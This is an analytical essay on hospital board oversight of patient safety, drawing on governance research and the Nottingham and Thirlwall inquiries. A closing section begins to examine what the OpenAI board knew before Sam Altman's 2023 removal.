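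The guardians remain, but the national office that trained and supported them closed on 30 June 2026. Penny Dash had recommended closing it in her review of patient safety for the government. Under NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, NHS England now supports the guardians' networks and provides their basic training, while local organisations must look after their own guardians and publish their contact details. NHS England collects national figures only from trusts and the regional boards that plan services, and has paused collecting them from general practices and private providers. The national office's separate reviews of particular groups of staff have stopped. New guardians must complete six training modules before they take a case, according to NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up development and support*.

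Some people NHS England consulted feared that guardians would be reluctant to take a difficult case to a regulator. NHS England has promised to keep the staff who advise guardians suitably separate from those who handle whistleblowing reports. Patient Safety Learning (2026) passed on a warning from experts, first reported in the Health Service Journal, that the change would have a "chilling effect". The number of cases would be a poor test of that prediction, for the same reason a count of reported falls is a poor test of safety. A director would learn more by asking staff whether they had kept a concern to themselves, and why.

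### Finding a problem and wasting the discovery

Leaders can also listen to a warning, act on it energetically and still misunderstand the problem. *How not to waste a crisis* compares three English teaching hospitals, under invented names, that were all trying hard to become safer. The researchers interviewed 99 people and spent 246 hours observing work at two of them.

After a cluster of serious incidents shocked the leaders at Appleby, they decided that the main cause was the behaviour of clinical staff. They wrote rules on things like prescribing oxygen, audited whether people followed them and reprimanded those who did not. Nurses and doctors thought the real problems were short staffing, scarce resources and the building itself. One senior sister, who had been giving oxygen for 28 years, resented the idea of somebody much younger checking whether she could put a mask on a patient. Another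 nurse objected to a three-page assessment on the same subject. The leaders had noticed a real danger, but their response took up time that nurses were already short of.

The staff may have been wrong about the cause. Ward staff have reasons to blame resources, just as managers have reasons to blame behaviour. The leaders could have checked by comparing incidents on well-staffed and short-staffed shifts, or by asking nurses what had happened just before each incident.

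Berryton's leaders began with a new electronic prescribing system, which could flag allergies and possible dosing errors and produced data on missed doses. When something serious happened, the leaders investigated both the staff's actions and the systems around them, which many staff welcomed. But they had partly defined the problem by what the computer could count, and missed doses were easy to find in the data, unlike poor choices of drug. Nurses, who give most of the drugs, therefore came under closer scrutiny than the doctors who prescribe them, and some nurses began writing long notes to protect themselves.

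Cherryville also had a series of serious incidents and near misses. An executive told staff about a patient who had died of an infection from a line into the bloodstream, and said the hospital could not call itself a centre of excellence while such things happened. Managers then asked staff for solutions, gave team leaders resources for improvement projects and sent each ward its own figures. Executives visited the wards to discuss concerns. A risk manager there said the visits mattered because staff who fill in incident forms and never hear what happened eventually stop reporting.

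Most of the Cherryville staff the researchers interviewed liked this approach, and the researchers thought it the most likely of the three to last. Their conclusions are cautious because they had no measure of whether patients were safer at any of the hospitals, and Cherryville was the only one where they could not observe the work. With only 24 interviews there, they may have missed the approach's drawbacks.

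Working out a problem with staff also takes time, which leaders may not have when patients are in danger. Leaders can deal with the danger first and keep an open mind about its cause. If a drip pump delivers the wrong dose, somebody should take it off the ward that afternoon. But before the hospital writes a policy on checking pumps, a manager should ask the nurses why they were using that one. They may have told someone months ago that the others were broken.

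## Do boards that look for problems run safer hospitals?

Looking for problems takes up a lot of directors' time, and researchers have tried to find out whether patients benefit, mostly by asking directors how their board works and comparing the answers with the hospital's results. Hospitals with attentive boards tend to have better scores, more clearly in the United States than in England. It is much less certain that the boards' attention causes the better scores.

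### What American board chairs reported

Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed the chairs of American hospital boards. According to HealthLeaders Media's *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern* (2009), they took the national quality scores of 3,410 nonprofit hospitals for treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, then randomly sampled 1,000 of the hospitals, oversampling the top and bottom tenths. Of the 1,000 chairs, 722 replied.

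In *Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list*, O'Reilly (2009) reports that only 44% of the board chairs said quality was one of the two main criteria their board used to judge the chief executive. The figure was 60% at high-performing hospitals and 30% at low-performing ones. Of all the hospitals, 63% had quality on the agenda of every board meeting, while 93% had financial performance. James Reinertsen, a consultant and former hospital chief executive, told O'Reilly that boards take delivering care "kind of for granted".

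Most chairs of low-performing hospitals thought their boards knew about quality. Of these chairs, 66% said their board had moderate or substantial expertise in it, against 87% at high-performing hospitals. When Jha and Epstein later surveyed English chairs, they concluded that chairs in both countries greatly overestimated how good their hospitals were. Many of the Australian directors in the 2012 survey that Duckett describes had probably made much the same mistake. One would expect this of comfort-seeking boards, but a chair who has never seen another hospital's figures could make the same mistake without avoiding bad news.

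The gap between 60% and 30% is large, but it would be a poor guide to any one hospital. Among 100 high-performing and 100 low-performing hospitals, 60 of the high performers and 30 of the low performers would have boards that put quality among the main criteria for judging the chief executive. A third of those 90 boards would therefore be running a low-performing hospital.

The chairs were also describing their own boards, and a chair who knows that the hospital has done well may remember the board as more attentive than it was. The scores covered 19 recommended practices for three conditions, so a hospital could score well if its board followed the required measures closely and looked at little else. Dixon-Woods and colleagues would call that a sign of comfort-seeking, but in this survey it could count as engagement.

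Jiang and colleagues surveyed 490 American hospitals and linked dashboards to lower mortality. They also tested other board habits. The figures below come from *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*. The first number in each pair is for hospitals whose boards had the habit, and the second is for the rest.

| What the board did | Recommended care given (%) | Mortality score (lower is better) |
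|---|---|---|
| Had a quality committee | 83.8 / 80.2 | 6.2 / 7.9 |
| Put a specific item on quality in its meetings | 83.2 / 78.5 | 6.5 / 8.6 |
| Judged executives partly on quality and safety | 83.1 / 80.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Heard what managers had done after adverse events | 82.5 / 81.8 | 7.0 / 6.6 |
| Taught its members about quality | 82.8 / 81.9 | 7.0 / 6.9 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two were not. The last two include hearing about adverse events, the habit in the table closest to problem-sensing, so the result seems to count against the idea that problem-sensing saves lives. But in an earlier survey by the same team, 83% of boards followed up on adverse events, which leaves few boards to compare them with. Hearing a report is also very different from testing whether the remedy worked.

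The significant differences are suspiciously large. For example, hospitals with a quality committee had a mortality score about a fifth lower than those without one. As with dashboards, the hospitals with committees were probably better run in other ways too, and most of this research can't separate the effect of the committee from the effect of better management. Of the review's 19 studies of managers and boards, 18 measured everything at a single point in time, and only one reported adequate controls for other differences between hospitals.

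### A weaker link in England

In the English survey, published in 2013, 132 of 171 chairs replied. *US hospital boards less engaged in quality than English counterparts*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that nearly a third said their board members had substantial experience in quality of care, compared with 19% in the United States. English boards also spent a larger share of their time on quality, but the link between a board's engagement and its hospital's performance was generally weaker than in the United States.

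Engagement may matter less than the American results suggested, or the survey may have missed a real link because it covered fewer hospitals. A third possibility is that English boards were too similar for the survey to show a difference. If regulators expect every board to discuss quality, boards that do so out of duty will give the same answer as boards that are curious. American surveys may now have this problem too, because a question that about nine in ten boards answer the same way does little to distinguish good boards from bad ones. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) reports that 89% of boards rely on patient safety indicators and 91% on clinical quality indicators.

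Russell Mannion led a national study of English boards that asked different people about the board and the hospital, which avoided one weakness of the chairs' surveys. Directors rated their own board's competencies, and the researchers compared the ratings with what staff thought. According to Smith (2024), in *Witness Statement of Professor Judith Smith*, where boards had certain competencies, staff were more confident about raising concerns and more confident that the organisation would act on them. But *Do hospital boards matter for better, safer, patient care?* (2017) reports that the study found largely inconsistent and non-significant links between board competencies and the hospitals' overall quality and safety measures.

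Those two results can both be right. Staff who speak up more may prevent some harm without changing a hospital-wide average, which also depends on staffing, buildings and how ill the patients are. Still, anyone who claims that better boards mean safer patients in England has to explain why the largest English study found so little evidence of it in the outcomes.

Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Board And Management Practices Are Strongly Related To Hospital Performance*, examined how boards might affect care. They combined surveys of hospitals in both countries that covered front-line managers as well as boards. Hospitals with high-quality care managed their wards better, in areas such as monitoring and setting targets. Relias Media's *Better leadership management leads to better quality* quotes their finding that management scores were higher where boards paid more attention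 to quality and used clinical data effectively. This makes it more plausible that boards influence care through the managers below them, but doesn't establish it, because a capable chief executive could improve both the papers the board receives and the management of the wards.

Smith, a professor of health policy, told the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital, that research "confirms the connection" between effective boards and better, safer care. The main studies she cited, published between 2013 and 2018, did find a connection, but they don't show that the boards caused the results.

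### Researchers in the boardroom

Surveys reveal little about how directors behave in meetings. Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2017), in *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?*, watched 60 hours of meetings at 15 English organisations between 2014 and 2016, interviewed board members 65 times and read the boards' papers. They rated each board on eight dimensions, such as how it used data and how directors questioned one another, and combined the ratings into a score for "maturity" in improving quality. Five boards scored high, two scored low, and the other eight fell in between.

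The mature boards did much of what Dixon-Woods and colleagues call problem-sensing. At one trust, the chair visited wards unannounced and the chief executive read every complaint letter. In one meeting, when directors came to a weak figure for operating theatre use, the chair asked which hospitals were good at this and whom they could talk to. In less mature organisations, executives brought optimistic forecasts or put a positive spin on poor results. A new chair at one of them told an executive that the board needed realistic thinking, without "an element of wishful thinking".

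The observations also cast doubt on the American practice of counting the minutes a board spends on quality. Some mature boards spent little time on quality in the main meeting because they trusted their quality committee to handle the detail and discussed only what it passed up. One low-scoring board discussed quality at length in the full meeting because its committee had failed to reach a quorum three times. A survey might have rated that board as more engaged than the mature ones.

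Jones and colleagues did not compare maturity with patient outcomes, so the study describes curious boards without testing whether patients fare better under them. Comparing maturity with regulators' ratings would also be partly circular, because the researchers chose three of the trusts for their different ratings from a regulator and used those three to help define high, medium and low maturity.

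Chambers and colleagues, in *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards*, did make a comparison with ratings. They received 381 survey responses from directors and board secretaries at 139 of England's 154 hospital trusts, and studied six trusts in depth. They argue for a "restless" board that keeps going out to find problems, looks for solutions and never assumes that care is good enough. One chair in the case studies described making "dawn raids" to find out what nobody had fixed.

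Directors scored from 0 to 10 how strongly their board emphasised each of five purposes. Those at trusts that the Care Quality Commission, the national inspectorate, rated as better led gave higher scores for all five, and the gap was widest for holding executives to account. This fits the idea of the restless board, but inspectors who admire a board will give it a good rating for leadership whether or not patients are safer. Only 20% of those invited replied, and directors generally know their trust's rating, which could affect how they describe their board.

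In the same survey, directors felt they knew more about what mattered to regulators than about what mattered to patients or staff. About three years earlier, the Stafford public inquiry had criticised a board for much the same imbalance.

A board can look for problems without being suspicious of its staff. For *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety*, Millar, Freeman and Mannion (2015) interviewed ten people who worked on patient safety nationally, at places such as regulators and the health department. They argue that boards have relied too heavily on targets and risk ratings, and should build trust with staff while checking what they hear against several sources. One interviewee said non-executives were "fearful of what the right questions are", especially when facing clinicians. Another advised directors to become wary when one presenter after another is delighted with how things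 are going. Interviews with ten well-placed people can't establish that trust makes patients safer, and the researchers acknowledge that such interviews leave out less prominent voices.

People disagree about how far boards should trust their staff. A medical director in one of Chambers and colleagues' case studies thought an inspector was hinting that the board was "daft to trust people". The chair of one of the most mature boards that Jones and colleagues observed said directors had to trust their staff, since they could not follow every patient. Stafford's directors would have said the same. The difference between the two boards lies in whether anyone later goes to the ward or reads the letters, which is hard to see in a meeting.

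### Meetings as theatre

English hospital boards hold part of their meetings in public. Executives know that reporters, campaigners and inspectors may be watching, so they have good reason to settle arguments beforehand. A sceptic could go further and argue that researchers are often watching a display of oversight. On this view, a board that has learned what inspectors like will ask a few probing questions, hear a patient's story and record some challenge in the minutes. Researchers then count these practices as good governance, and they appear in the next year's guidance for other boards to copy.

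Chambers and colleagues watched one such display, a public board meeting that was "very stage managed", with hardly any cross-questioning. Straight afterwards, the trust's executives answered a wide range of questions from its governors, who are local members and staff meant to hold the non-executives to account. Governors may not be much of a safeguard elsewhere. Smith cites research that found their role was too often largely symbolic.

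*Explaining organisational responses to a board-level quality improvement intervention* (Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "staged board" for a trust where executives had already made the decisions and the full board only ratified them. The trust's medical director said that everything at the board was "highly rehearsed", and its director of nursing said of the governance of quality, "I think we play at it". The national regulator rated this trust "good". Either a trust can have a staged board without being a bad hospital, or the staging misled the regulator.

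Oversight can be useful even when board members are performing for an audience. An executive who has to answer questions about infections in public may visit the wards to find out the answers. Serious discussion can also happen in private. In their study of 15 organisations, Jones and colleagues saw only the public part of meetings and no committees, so they may have underrated some boards and overrated others. Still, the sceptic's argument makes good questions in a public meeting weaker evidence of curiosity.

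### Which comes first, the good hospital or the curious board?

The sceptic also argues that success gives boards the time and confidence to look for problems. Directors at a failing hospital spend their meetings on the deficit and the regulator's latest demands, while those at a successful one have time to ask about operating theatres and less to fear from bad news.

Jones and colleagues' 2018 study offers the best evidence for this, because it followed an attempt to change boards. Six English trusts each paid £5,000 for a programme that helped directors assess their own work and plan improvements across the organisation. Two changed their processes as intended, and one adapted the programme usefully. The other three got no clear benefit. One of these was the staged board, and another used the programme mainly to prepare documents for its foundation trust application.

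The last of the three was keen at first, but it was already in "special measures", under which a failing trust must follow an improvement plan imposed from outside. It had cut all its clinical governance posts to save money, so it had nobody to do the work. Its chair said he or she would have taken part fully if the programme had helped the trust get out of special measures. By contrast, a trust that met its national targets had faced fewer outside demands and had negotiated extra money for improvement.

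Failing trusts also struggle to keep directors. In a study of 145 organisations that Jones and colleagues cite, 72% of executives at low-performing organisations had been appointed within the past year, compared with 20% at high-performing ones. Newly appointed directors may not yet know which wards have problems.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 50 hospitals have money and staff to spare and harm 20 patients in every 1,000, while 50 stretched hospitals harm 30. Assume that boards make no difference at all to harm, but that 30 of the comfortable hospitals and only 15 of the stretched ones have curious boards. The average rates are:

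curious boards: (30 × 20 + 15 × 30) ÷ 45 = 23.3

other boards: (20 × 20 + 35 × 30) ÷ 55 = 26.4

A survey would find about 12% less harm in hospitals with curious boards, even though the boards' curiosity had prevented none. Researchers could discover that curiosity made no difference by comparing hospitals that aren't stretched only with one another, but they would need to measure how stretched each hospital is.

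Some evidence points the other way. One of the trusts that benefited from the programme was rated "requires improvement", so a trust did not have to be doing well already to benefit. Veronesi and colleagues followed hospitals over time, and their results suggest that having more clinicians on the board improves performance, rather than that good hospitals attract more clinicians. In their 2017 study, Jones and colleagues found at least three clinicians on every mature board, and saw these clinicians explain trends and connect staffing figures with patients' experience. But a board with clinicians is not necessarily curious. At one trust, a director of nursing talked at length about how well she knew the front line, in a way that discouraged non-executives from asking more.

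A board's search for problems and its hospital's safety probably influence each other. A board that finds a fault early has fewer crises later, which leaves it more time to look for the next fault. If so, a survey taken in a single year will overstate the board's effect on safety, though some of that effect is real.

### How researchers could find out

None of these studies scored boards on comfort-seeking. The maturity rating comes closest, since it covers whether boards use soft data and look for information before a crisis, but it combines these with things like training and the order of the agenda.

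A questionnaire is a bad way to measure comfort-seeking, because a board that trusts good news too readily will also rate itself too highly. Researchers could instead ask directors to estimate their hospital's infection rate, its rank among similar hospitals and the share of staff who would be happy to be treated there, then compare the estimates with the true figures. Directors who are consistently too optimistic, even though the figures were in their board papers, have been avoiding or discounting bad news. Giving every board the figures first would help separate these directors from those who never received them.

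Researchers would ideally run a randomised trial to find out whether a board's curiosity protects patients. Half the boards might receive a sample of unedited complaint letters and an outsider's report on a randomly chosen ward every month. The researchers would need to count harm from patients' notes rather than incident reports, since a curious board may encourage staff to report more incidents, making its hospital look worse.

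The main obstacle is the number of hospitals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance, a simple trial needs roughly:

hospitals in each group = 16 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the reduction in harm divided by the standard deviation of harm rates between hospitals. Suppose hospitals harm an average of 25 patients per 1,000, with a standard deviation of 5. If the letters and reports cut harm by 10%, or 2.5 patients per 1,000, then *d* is 0.5 and the trial needs 128 hospitals in total. If they cut it by 5%, which would still be well worth having, the trial needs 512. England had 154 hospital trusts when Chambers and colleagues did their survey. Measuring harm beforehand would reduce the number needed, because researchers could adjust for each hospital's starting rate. If the rates before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the trial would need about 184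 hospitals instead of 512, which is still too many for England alone. Recruiting hospitals would also be hard, as it was for the trial of control-chart training.

A cheaper study could follow hospitals as their chairs change, rating how each board handles bad news before and after, and tracking harm to patients for several years. But hospitals often replace a chair after a terrible year, and the next year is likely to be better whoever takes over. To be fair, the study would need to compare these hospitals with others that had an equally terrible year and kept their chair.

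## Hospital inquiries from 2015 to 2026: when leaders were told and did not act

Unlike surveys, public inquiries can sometimes reconstruct what a particular board knew on a particular day, because the people who run them read private papers and question the directors. Inquiries examine hospitals that failed, so they can't show how common failure is, but they help to separate three explanations for it: the directors didn't look, nobody told them, or they knew and didn't act. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, as it did with BP's directors and the Texas City audits.

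### Maternity units where most births went well

Bill Kirkup, a doctor, led two of the investigations. In 2015 he reported on Furness General Hospital, part of the Morecambe Bay trust in north-west England, and found serious failures in the care of three mothers and 16 babies who died. In 2022 he reported on East Kent, where he judged that better care could have changed the outcome in 97 of the 202 cases he examined.

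The usual figures are not sensitive enough to reveal this kind of danger. Suppose a small unit delivers 1,000 babies a year, of whom an average of four would die even with good care. Poor care raises the average to six. The share of babies who survive falls from 99.6% to 99.4%, which few directors would notice on a dashboard. A control chart based on the old average would have an upper limit of ten deaths a year (4 + 3 × √4), and the unit would exceed it in only about one year in 23. In more than a quarter of years it would have four deaths or fewer, and the board might think care was improving.

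East Kent's leaders took comfort from the majority of births that ended well. They would have learned more from reading, one at a time, the few cases that went wrong. Leaders at both trusts had plenty of prompting to read such cases, because bereaved parents were pressing for answers.

### Nottingham: six critical reviews

Donna Ockenden, a midwife, published the largest maternity inquiry in NHS history on 24 June 2026. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Ockenden review into maternity services at Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026), more than 160 reviewers considered over 2,500 family cases, and more than 830 current and former staff contributed.

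The reviewers graded care from 0 to 3. In *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)*, Coates-Walker and Mills (2026) explain that grade 2 means different care might have changed the outcome, and grade 3 means it would reasonably be expected to have changed it. They report that 21% of maternity cases fell into these two grades combined, while the Florence Nightingale Foundation, a nursing charity, gives 22%. Both figures cover only the families in the review, not all births at Nottingham.

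Accounts of what the Nottingham board knew seem to conflict. The Week's *‘Abysmally inadequate’ maternity care laid bare in Nottingham* reports that the board and other leaders had known for over a decade that maternity services were failing, but "sidelined or ignored" the problems. The Florence Nightingale Foundation reports that board members did not consistently see significant issues and that midwifery leaders had no direct access to the board.

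Both can be true if directors knew that the service was poor without hearing about particular incidents. Between 2015 and 2022 the trust commissioned six outside reviews of maternity culture and governance. All six were critical, and none led to lasting change. The reviews would have warned directors about the service unless executives withheld the findings.

Commissioning a review can comfort directors, because the review takes months and in the meantime they can tell a regulator or a grieving family that they are dealing with the matter. Stafford's board similarly tended to treat starting a remedy as enough. At Nottingham, five people served as director of midwifery between 2017 and 2021, including three interim appointments within six months, so whoever received a review was likely to have left before anyone asked what had come of it.

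In *CGIUKI's Ockenden review holds governance lessons for boards across the NHS*, Linda Ford, head of the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, criticises boards for being reluctant to ask hard questions. She adds that a board can't act on risks that others have hidden from it. Some people at Nottingham do seem to have hidden information. Coates-Walker and Mills report a finding that someone intentionally deleted clinical records in many cases, which is now a matter for the police.

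That is a fair defence for a director who never saw a deleted record, but it doesn't apply to the staff shortage, which people at the trust had known about since at least 2010. The review also found too little funding, so the board may have known that it needed more midwives but been unable to pay for them. Whether this was a failure to act depends partly on what else the board spent money on and whether it told anyone that the unit was unsafe.

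### The Countess of Chester: the doctors' warning

At the Countess of Chester Hospital, in north-west England, between one and three babies a year had died for several years in the neonatal unit, which looks after premature and sick newborns. Eight then died in the second half of 2015 and five in the first half of 2016. Consultants began to fear that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was deliberately harming babies, and two senior doctors went to the boardroom and told the directors about their concerns.

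A jury convicted Letby in 2023 of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder six others, and a second jury convicted her of another attempted murder in 2024. Ham (2026) notes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, is considering whether to refer her case for appeal.

The governance question is the same whether or not Letby is guilty. In July 2016 the directors could not know whether anyone had harmed the babies, but they knew that doctors feared it. They delayed an investigation that would have been into a murderer or, if she is innocent, might have cleared her while memories were fresh.

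Lady Justice Thirlwall led the public inquiry into how the hospital responded, and published her report on 15 September 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) sets out her main findings. She found a complete failure at every level to use safeguarding procedures, which exist to protect children and vulnerable adults from abuse. She concluded that earlier action would have saved some of the babies. That conclusion depends on the convictions, which it was not her role to re-examine.

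### The meeting of 14 July 2016

The Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Minutes of the Meeting Held on Thursday, 14th July 2016* (2016) are an unusually detailed record of the board's extraordinary private meeting about the deaths. The chair, Sir Duncan Nichol, attended with three other non-executives, six executives and two consultants, Ravi Jayaram and Steve Brearey, who led the neonatal unit. Two non-executives had sent apologies. The table lists the explanations discussed for the deaths and the evidence people gave.

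| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit was too busy. | It had up to 19 cots in use, against a normal 14. | Brearey said its workload was comparable with other units'. |
| It had too few nurses. | It met the staffing standard 50% of the time, against 64% nationally. | Warrington's unit met the standard 20% of the time and had one death. |
| The babies were very ill. | Doctors had expected some of the deaths. | Other babies were stable, then collapsed and did not respond to correct treatment. |
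| A nurse was incompetent. | One nurse had been on shift for 10 of the 13 babies. | Nobody had raised concerns about her practice, and a visiting consultant had praised her. |
| A nurse was harming babies. | The same shift figure. Over three months when she worked days, there were no unexplained collapses at night. | The minutes record no direct evidence. |

Nichol accepted that staffing and the severity of the babies' illnesses did not account for the deaths. Tony Chambers, the chief executive, said the trust could not conclusively tell whether the rise was a statistical blip. But even if the unit's normal rate was three deaths a year, the top of its earlier range, the probability of 13 or more in a given year by chance alone would be about one in 60,000. The true probability is somewhat higher, because people picked out the worst twelve months after the fact. Chance was still a very poor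 explanation, though ruling it out doesn't establish whether the cause was illness, infection, bad care or a crime.

The shift figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The nurse worked full-time, did overtime and was among the most highly trained on the unit, so she would have been present for many of the deaths whatever caused them. To judge the figure, the directors needed to know how many shifts she had worked and how often her colleagues had been present, and neither is in the minutes. The figure was a reason to have someone qualified investigate her, but it could not establish that she had harmed anyone.

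Wilkie, one of the non-executives, repeatedly raised the subject of the nurse. He accepted that there was no evidence that an individual was responsible, but said there was also no evidence that one was not. He said the trust's plan to supervise her implied that something was wrong, and asked why it was not appropriate to call the police. Later he asked whether supervision would rule out further trouble, and Brearey replied, "not completely".

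Chambers said the trust would phone the police if it believed deliberate harm was the only explanation, but that poor competence was the most plausible one. Brearey, who knew the unit best, had already told the board that he saw no problem with competence. The directors still chose supervised practice, skills checks, further analysis and an outside review. The unit had also stopped admitting the sickest babies, which made it safer whatever the cause.

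It is almost impossible to rule out every explanation except deliberate harm, so directors should not wait for that before calling the police. As with checks on a ward, the right threshold depends on how heavy a burden the investigation would be and how much harm it might prevent. A police investigation is a heavy burden, especially for an innocent nurse. But if the directors thought a needless investigation was one-twentieth as bad as another preventable death, they should have called the police once they saw a more than 5% chance that someone was deliberately harming patients and that another patient would die if they waited.

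The minutes also contain the directors' best defence. Both consultants took part in the discussion, and Jayaram said most of the paediatricians thought the measures were proportionate. When Nichol asked for alternatives, Jayaram said the only one was to go straight to the police, who would want hard evidence. A director hearing this could reasonably have thought the doctors agreed with the plan.

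The consultants agreed more reluctantly than it first appears. They had seen the executives' analysis only the day before, and Jayaram warned that the review might end without a conclusion and only cause delay. He also asked the secretary not to minute something he was about to say, so the record may omit the frankest remark of the meeting. The legal director, Cross, explained what he understood the police would do, but the minutes don't record his explanation or any suggestion of asking the police.

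Partway through, Chambers asked the board for assurance that the trust was taking the matter seriously, and the board agreed that it was. Non-executives are supposed to be the ones receiving assurance, and it should rest on evidence. Towards the end, another non-executive, Hopwood, asked how the findings would reach the board, and Chambers said that a dashboard would give it a clear view. A dashboard could have shown the directors that another baby had died, but they already had the numbers and had difficulty deciding what to do about them.

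### Ten months of reviews

The trust had already asked colleagues in Liverpool to look at the cases, but their review was inconclusive. Ian Harvey, the medical director, invited the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, the professional body for children's doctors, to send a team of four for two days. Jayaram thought two days was short. Fallon, a non-executive, asked whether the team would find a direct correlation if there was one, and Harvey assured her that it would uncover any issues. Nichol asked whether the reviewers would hear about the explicit concerns, and Harvey said he would raise them in his own interview.

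Relying on Harvey to pass on the suspicion was a weakness in the plan, because he and his fellow executives had not thought it strong enough to report. The consultants could have put it to the team in writing. But even a fully briefed team would have been poorly suited to the task. Doctors who visit a hospital for two days can judge its staffing, teamwork and records, but they can't question a suspect under caution or order forensic tests. Their failure to find a crime would therefore be little evidence that none had taken place.

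According to the Department of Health and Social Care, Thirlwall found that the college should have known, as soon as the trust engaged it, that this was a matter for the police. She also found that the Care Quality Commission had failed to consider the data and ask the right questions. As at Stafford, an outside body's involvement could reassure people even if nobody had investigated their concerns.

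The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* has chapters on two later expert reports, by Dr Hawdon and Dr McPartland, and on a grievance that occupied the trust from September 2016 to January 2017. Each process gave leaders another reason to wait. Ham says the board changed its mind about the police in May 2017, ten months after Wilkie had asked why nobody was calling them.

Some of this went beyond excessive caution. Thirlwall found "an exercise in spin" to avoid a referral to the police. According to Ham's summary, she criticised the chief executive, medical director and nursing director for obstructing an investigation and acting to protect the hospital's reputation. The non-executives had heard the central warning but, if she is right, they were relying on people who were managing impressions as well as sharing information.

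The babies in the criminal case died or collapsed between June 2015 and June 2016, so a different decision at the July meeting could not have protected them. It could have led to an earlier investigation and earlier answers for their parents, whom the trust left uninformed for years. The chances to protect the babies came before the meeting, when clinicians were raising concerns and nobody started safeguarding procedures. Ham suggests that the later delay may also have affected other babies and families.

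### Managers, boards and the pressures on them

Thirlwall made 17 recommendations. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations*, she asks NHS England to produce, by 31 March 2027, a one-page protocol for cases where someone suspects a health professional of deliberate harm. Managers would have to act on a concern raised in good faith, whether or not they believed it, unless it was obviously irrational or malicious. The first step would probably be to move the suspected person away from patients.

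At the Countess, this would have replaced Chambers's test with a much lower one, and nobody would have had to agree that a colleague might be a murderer before acting. It also means that some innocent staff will lose their normal work, at least for a while, because a colleague is mistaken. Hospitals can reduce that harm by investigating quickly, but they can't remove it without ignoring some true warnings.

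Thirlwall also wants to bar managers dismissed for serious misconduct from other NHS jobs, and to place an individual duty of candour on managers, a personal obligation to be open with patients and colleagues. Trusts already have a duty of candour as organisations, but Coates-Walker and Mills report that Nottingham failed to comply with it for many years, so there is a case for making named people responsible. Like other penalties, a personal duty will do more to deter a manager who spins the facts than one who sincerely thinks the doctors are wrong, so the protocol may matter more.

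Ham, a health policy scholar who has sat on several NHS boards, thinks Thirlwall focused on the wrong level of the organisation. The governance code gives the board final responsibility for failures in care, yet he says her report neither criticises the Countess's board nor offers a remedy for the governance failures it describes. He contrasts this with the inquiries into Stafford and children's heart surgery at Bristol, which both criticised boards. His claim about remedies is a little too strong, because Thirlwall does recommend safeguarding training for non-executives, board-level monitoring of every child's death, and a fixed route for taking worrying data to senior managers.

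Those measures would have helped most before July 2016. Harvey told the board that its data ran about six months behind, so closer monitoring might have alerted the directors to the rise in deaths while it was happening. By the extraordinary meeting, they knew about the rise but were unwilling to overrule the executives.

Ham is sympathetic about how hard that is. A chair typically works three days a week and a non-executive three to four days a month, so the board depends on executives for information and advice. Most non-executives also lack clinical expertise. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Training and regulation of managers* notes that the Countess's non-executives included accountants and people from business, and that the hospital's annual reports strongly emphasised finance. Ham wants more clinicians among non-executives, training in clinical data, visits to services, and people confident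 enough to challenge advice.

The July meeting supports the last of these better than the first. The room was full of people with clinical expertise, but the most persistent questions came from Wilkie, who called himself a lay person. Ham describes an unnamed non-executive, probably Wilkie, who challenged the executives' advice and had once been a local authority chief executive. Running a council may have taught him when to involve the police. But his questions changed nothing that day, and Ham writes that the other directors appear to have supported the chair. A non-executive in that position needs something stronger than another question, such as a recorded vote, a right to independent advice, or a call to the police.

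Dixon-Woods and Martin warn against overrating what leaders can achieve, and the warning applies to both Ham and Thirlwall. Appointing a new chair doesn't add trained midwives, and a manager who fears losing their career still has to run the hospital on the money available. Thirlwall acknowledges some of this, writing that the pressure on the NHS is probably greater now than in 2016 and quoting Lord Darzi's view that the service has too few managers with the right skills. Barring the worst managers won't by itself produce better ones. Still, calling the police in July 2016 would have cost the Countess almost nothing, so a shortage of money explains much less there than at Nottingham.

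Yvette Cooper, the health secretary, apologised to the families on the day Thirlwall reported and promised a full response to the recommendations. She pointed to a revised safeguarding framework that the NHS had published in April 2026, but accepted that the inquiry was calling for new action. After the Nottingham review, the government had committed to extending Martha's Rule to all maternity settings in England. The rule lets a patient, relative or member of staff who is worried about someone's condition ask for an urgent review by another clinical team, so a mother worried about her baby can get a second opinion even if the board hasn't noticed a problem.

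## What AI companies' leaders knew in four episodes, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has held an inquiry like Thirlwall's into an AI company. Outsiders learn about AI companies' leaders from former directors, court testimony, journalists and the companies' own reports, and seldom see the papers that directors read. They can therefore often tell that somebody in the company had a warning, but not whether the board did.

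### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Toner gave her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. In the transcript, *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said that the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while describing himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked.

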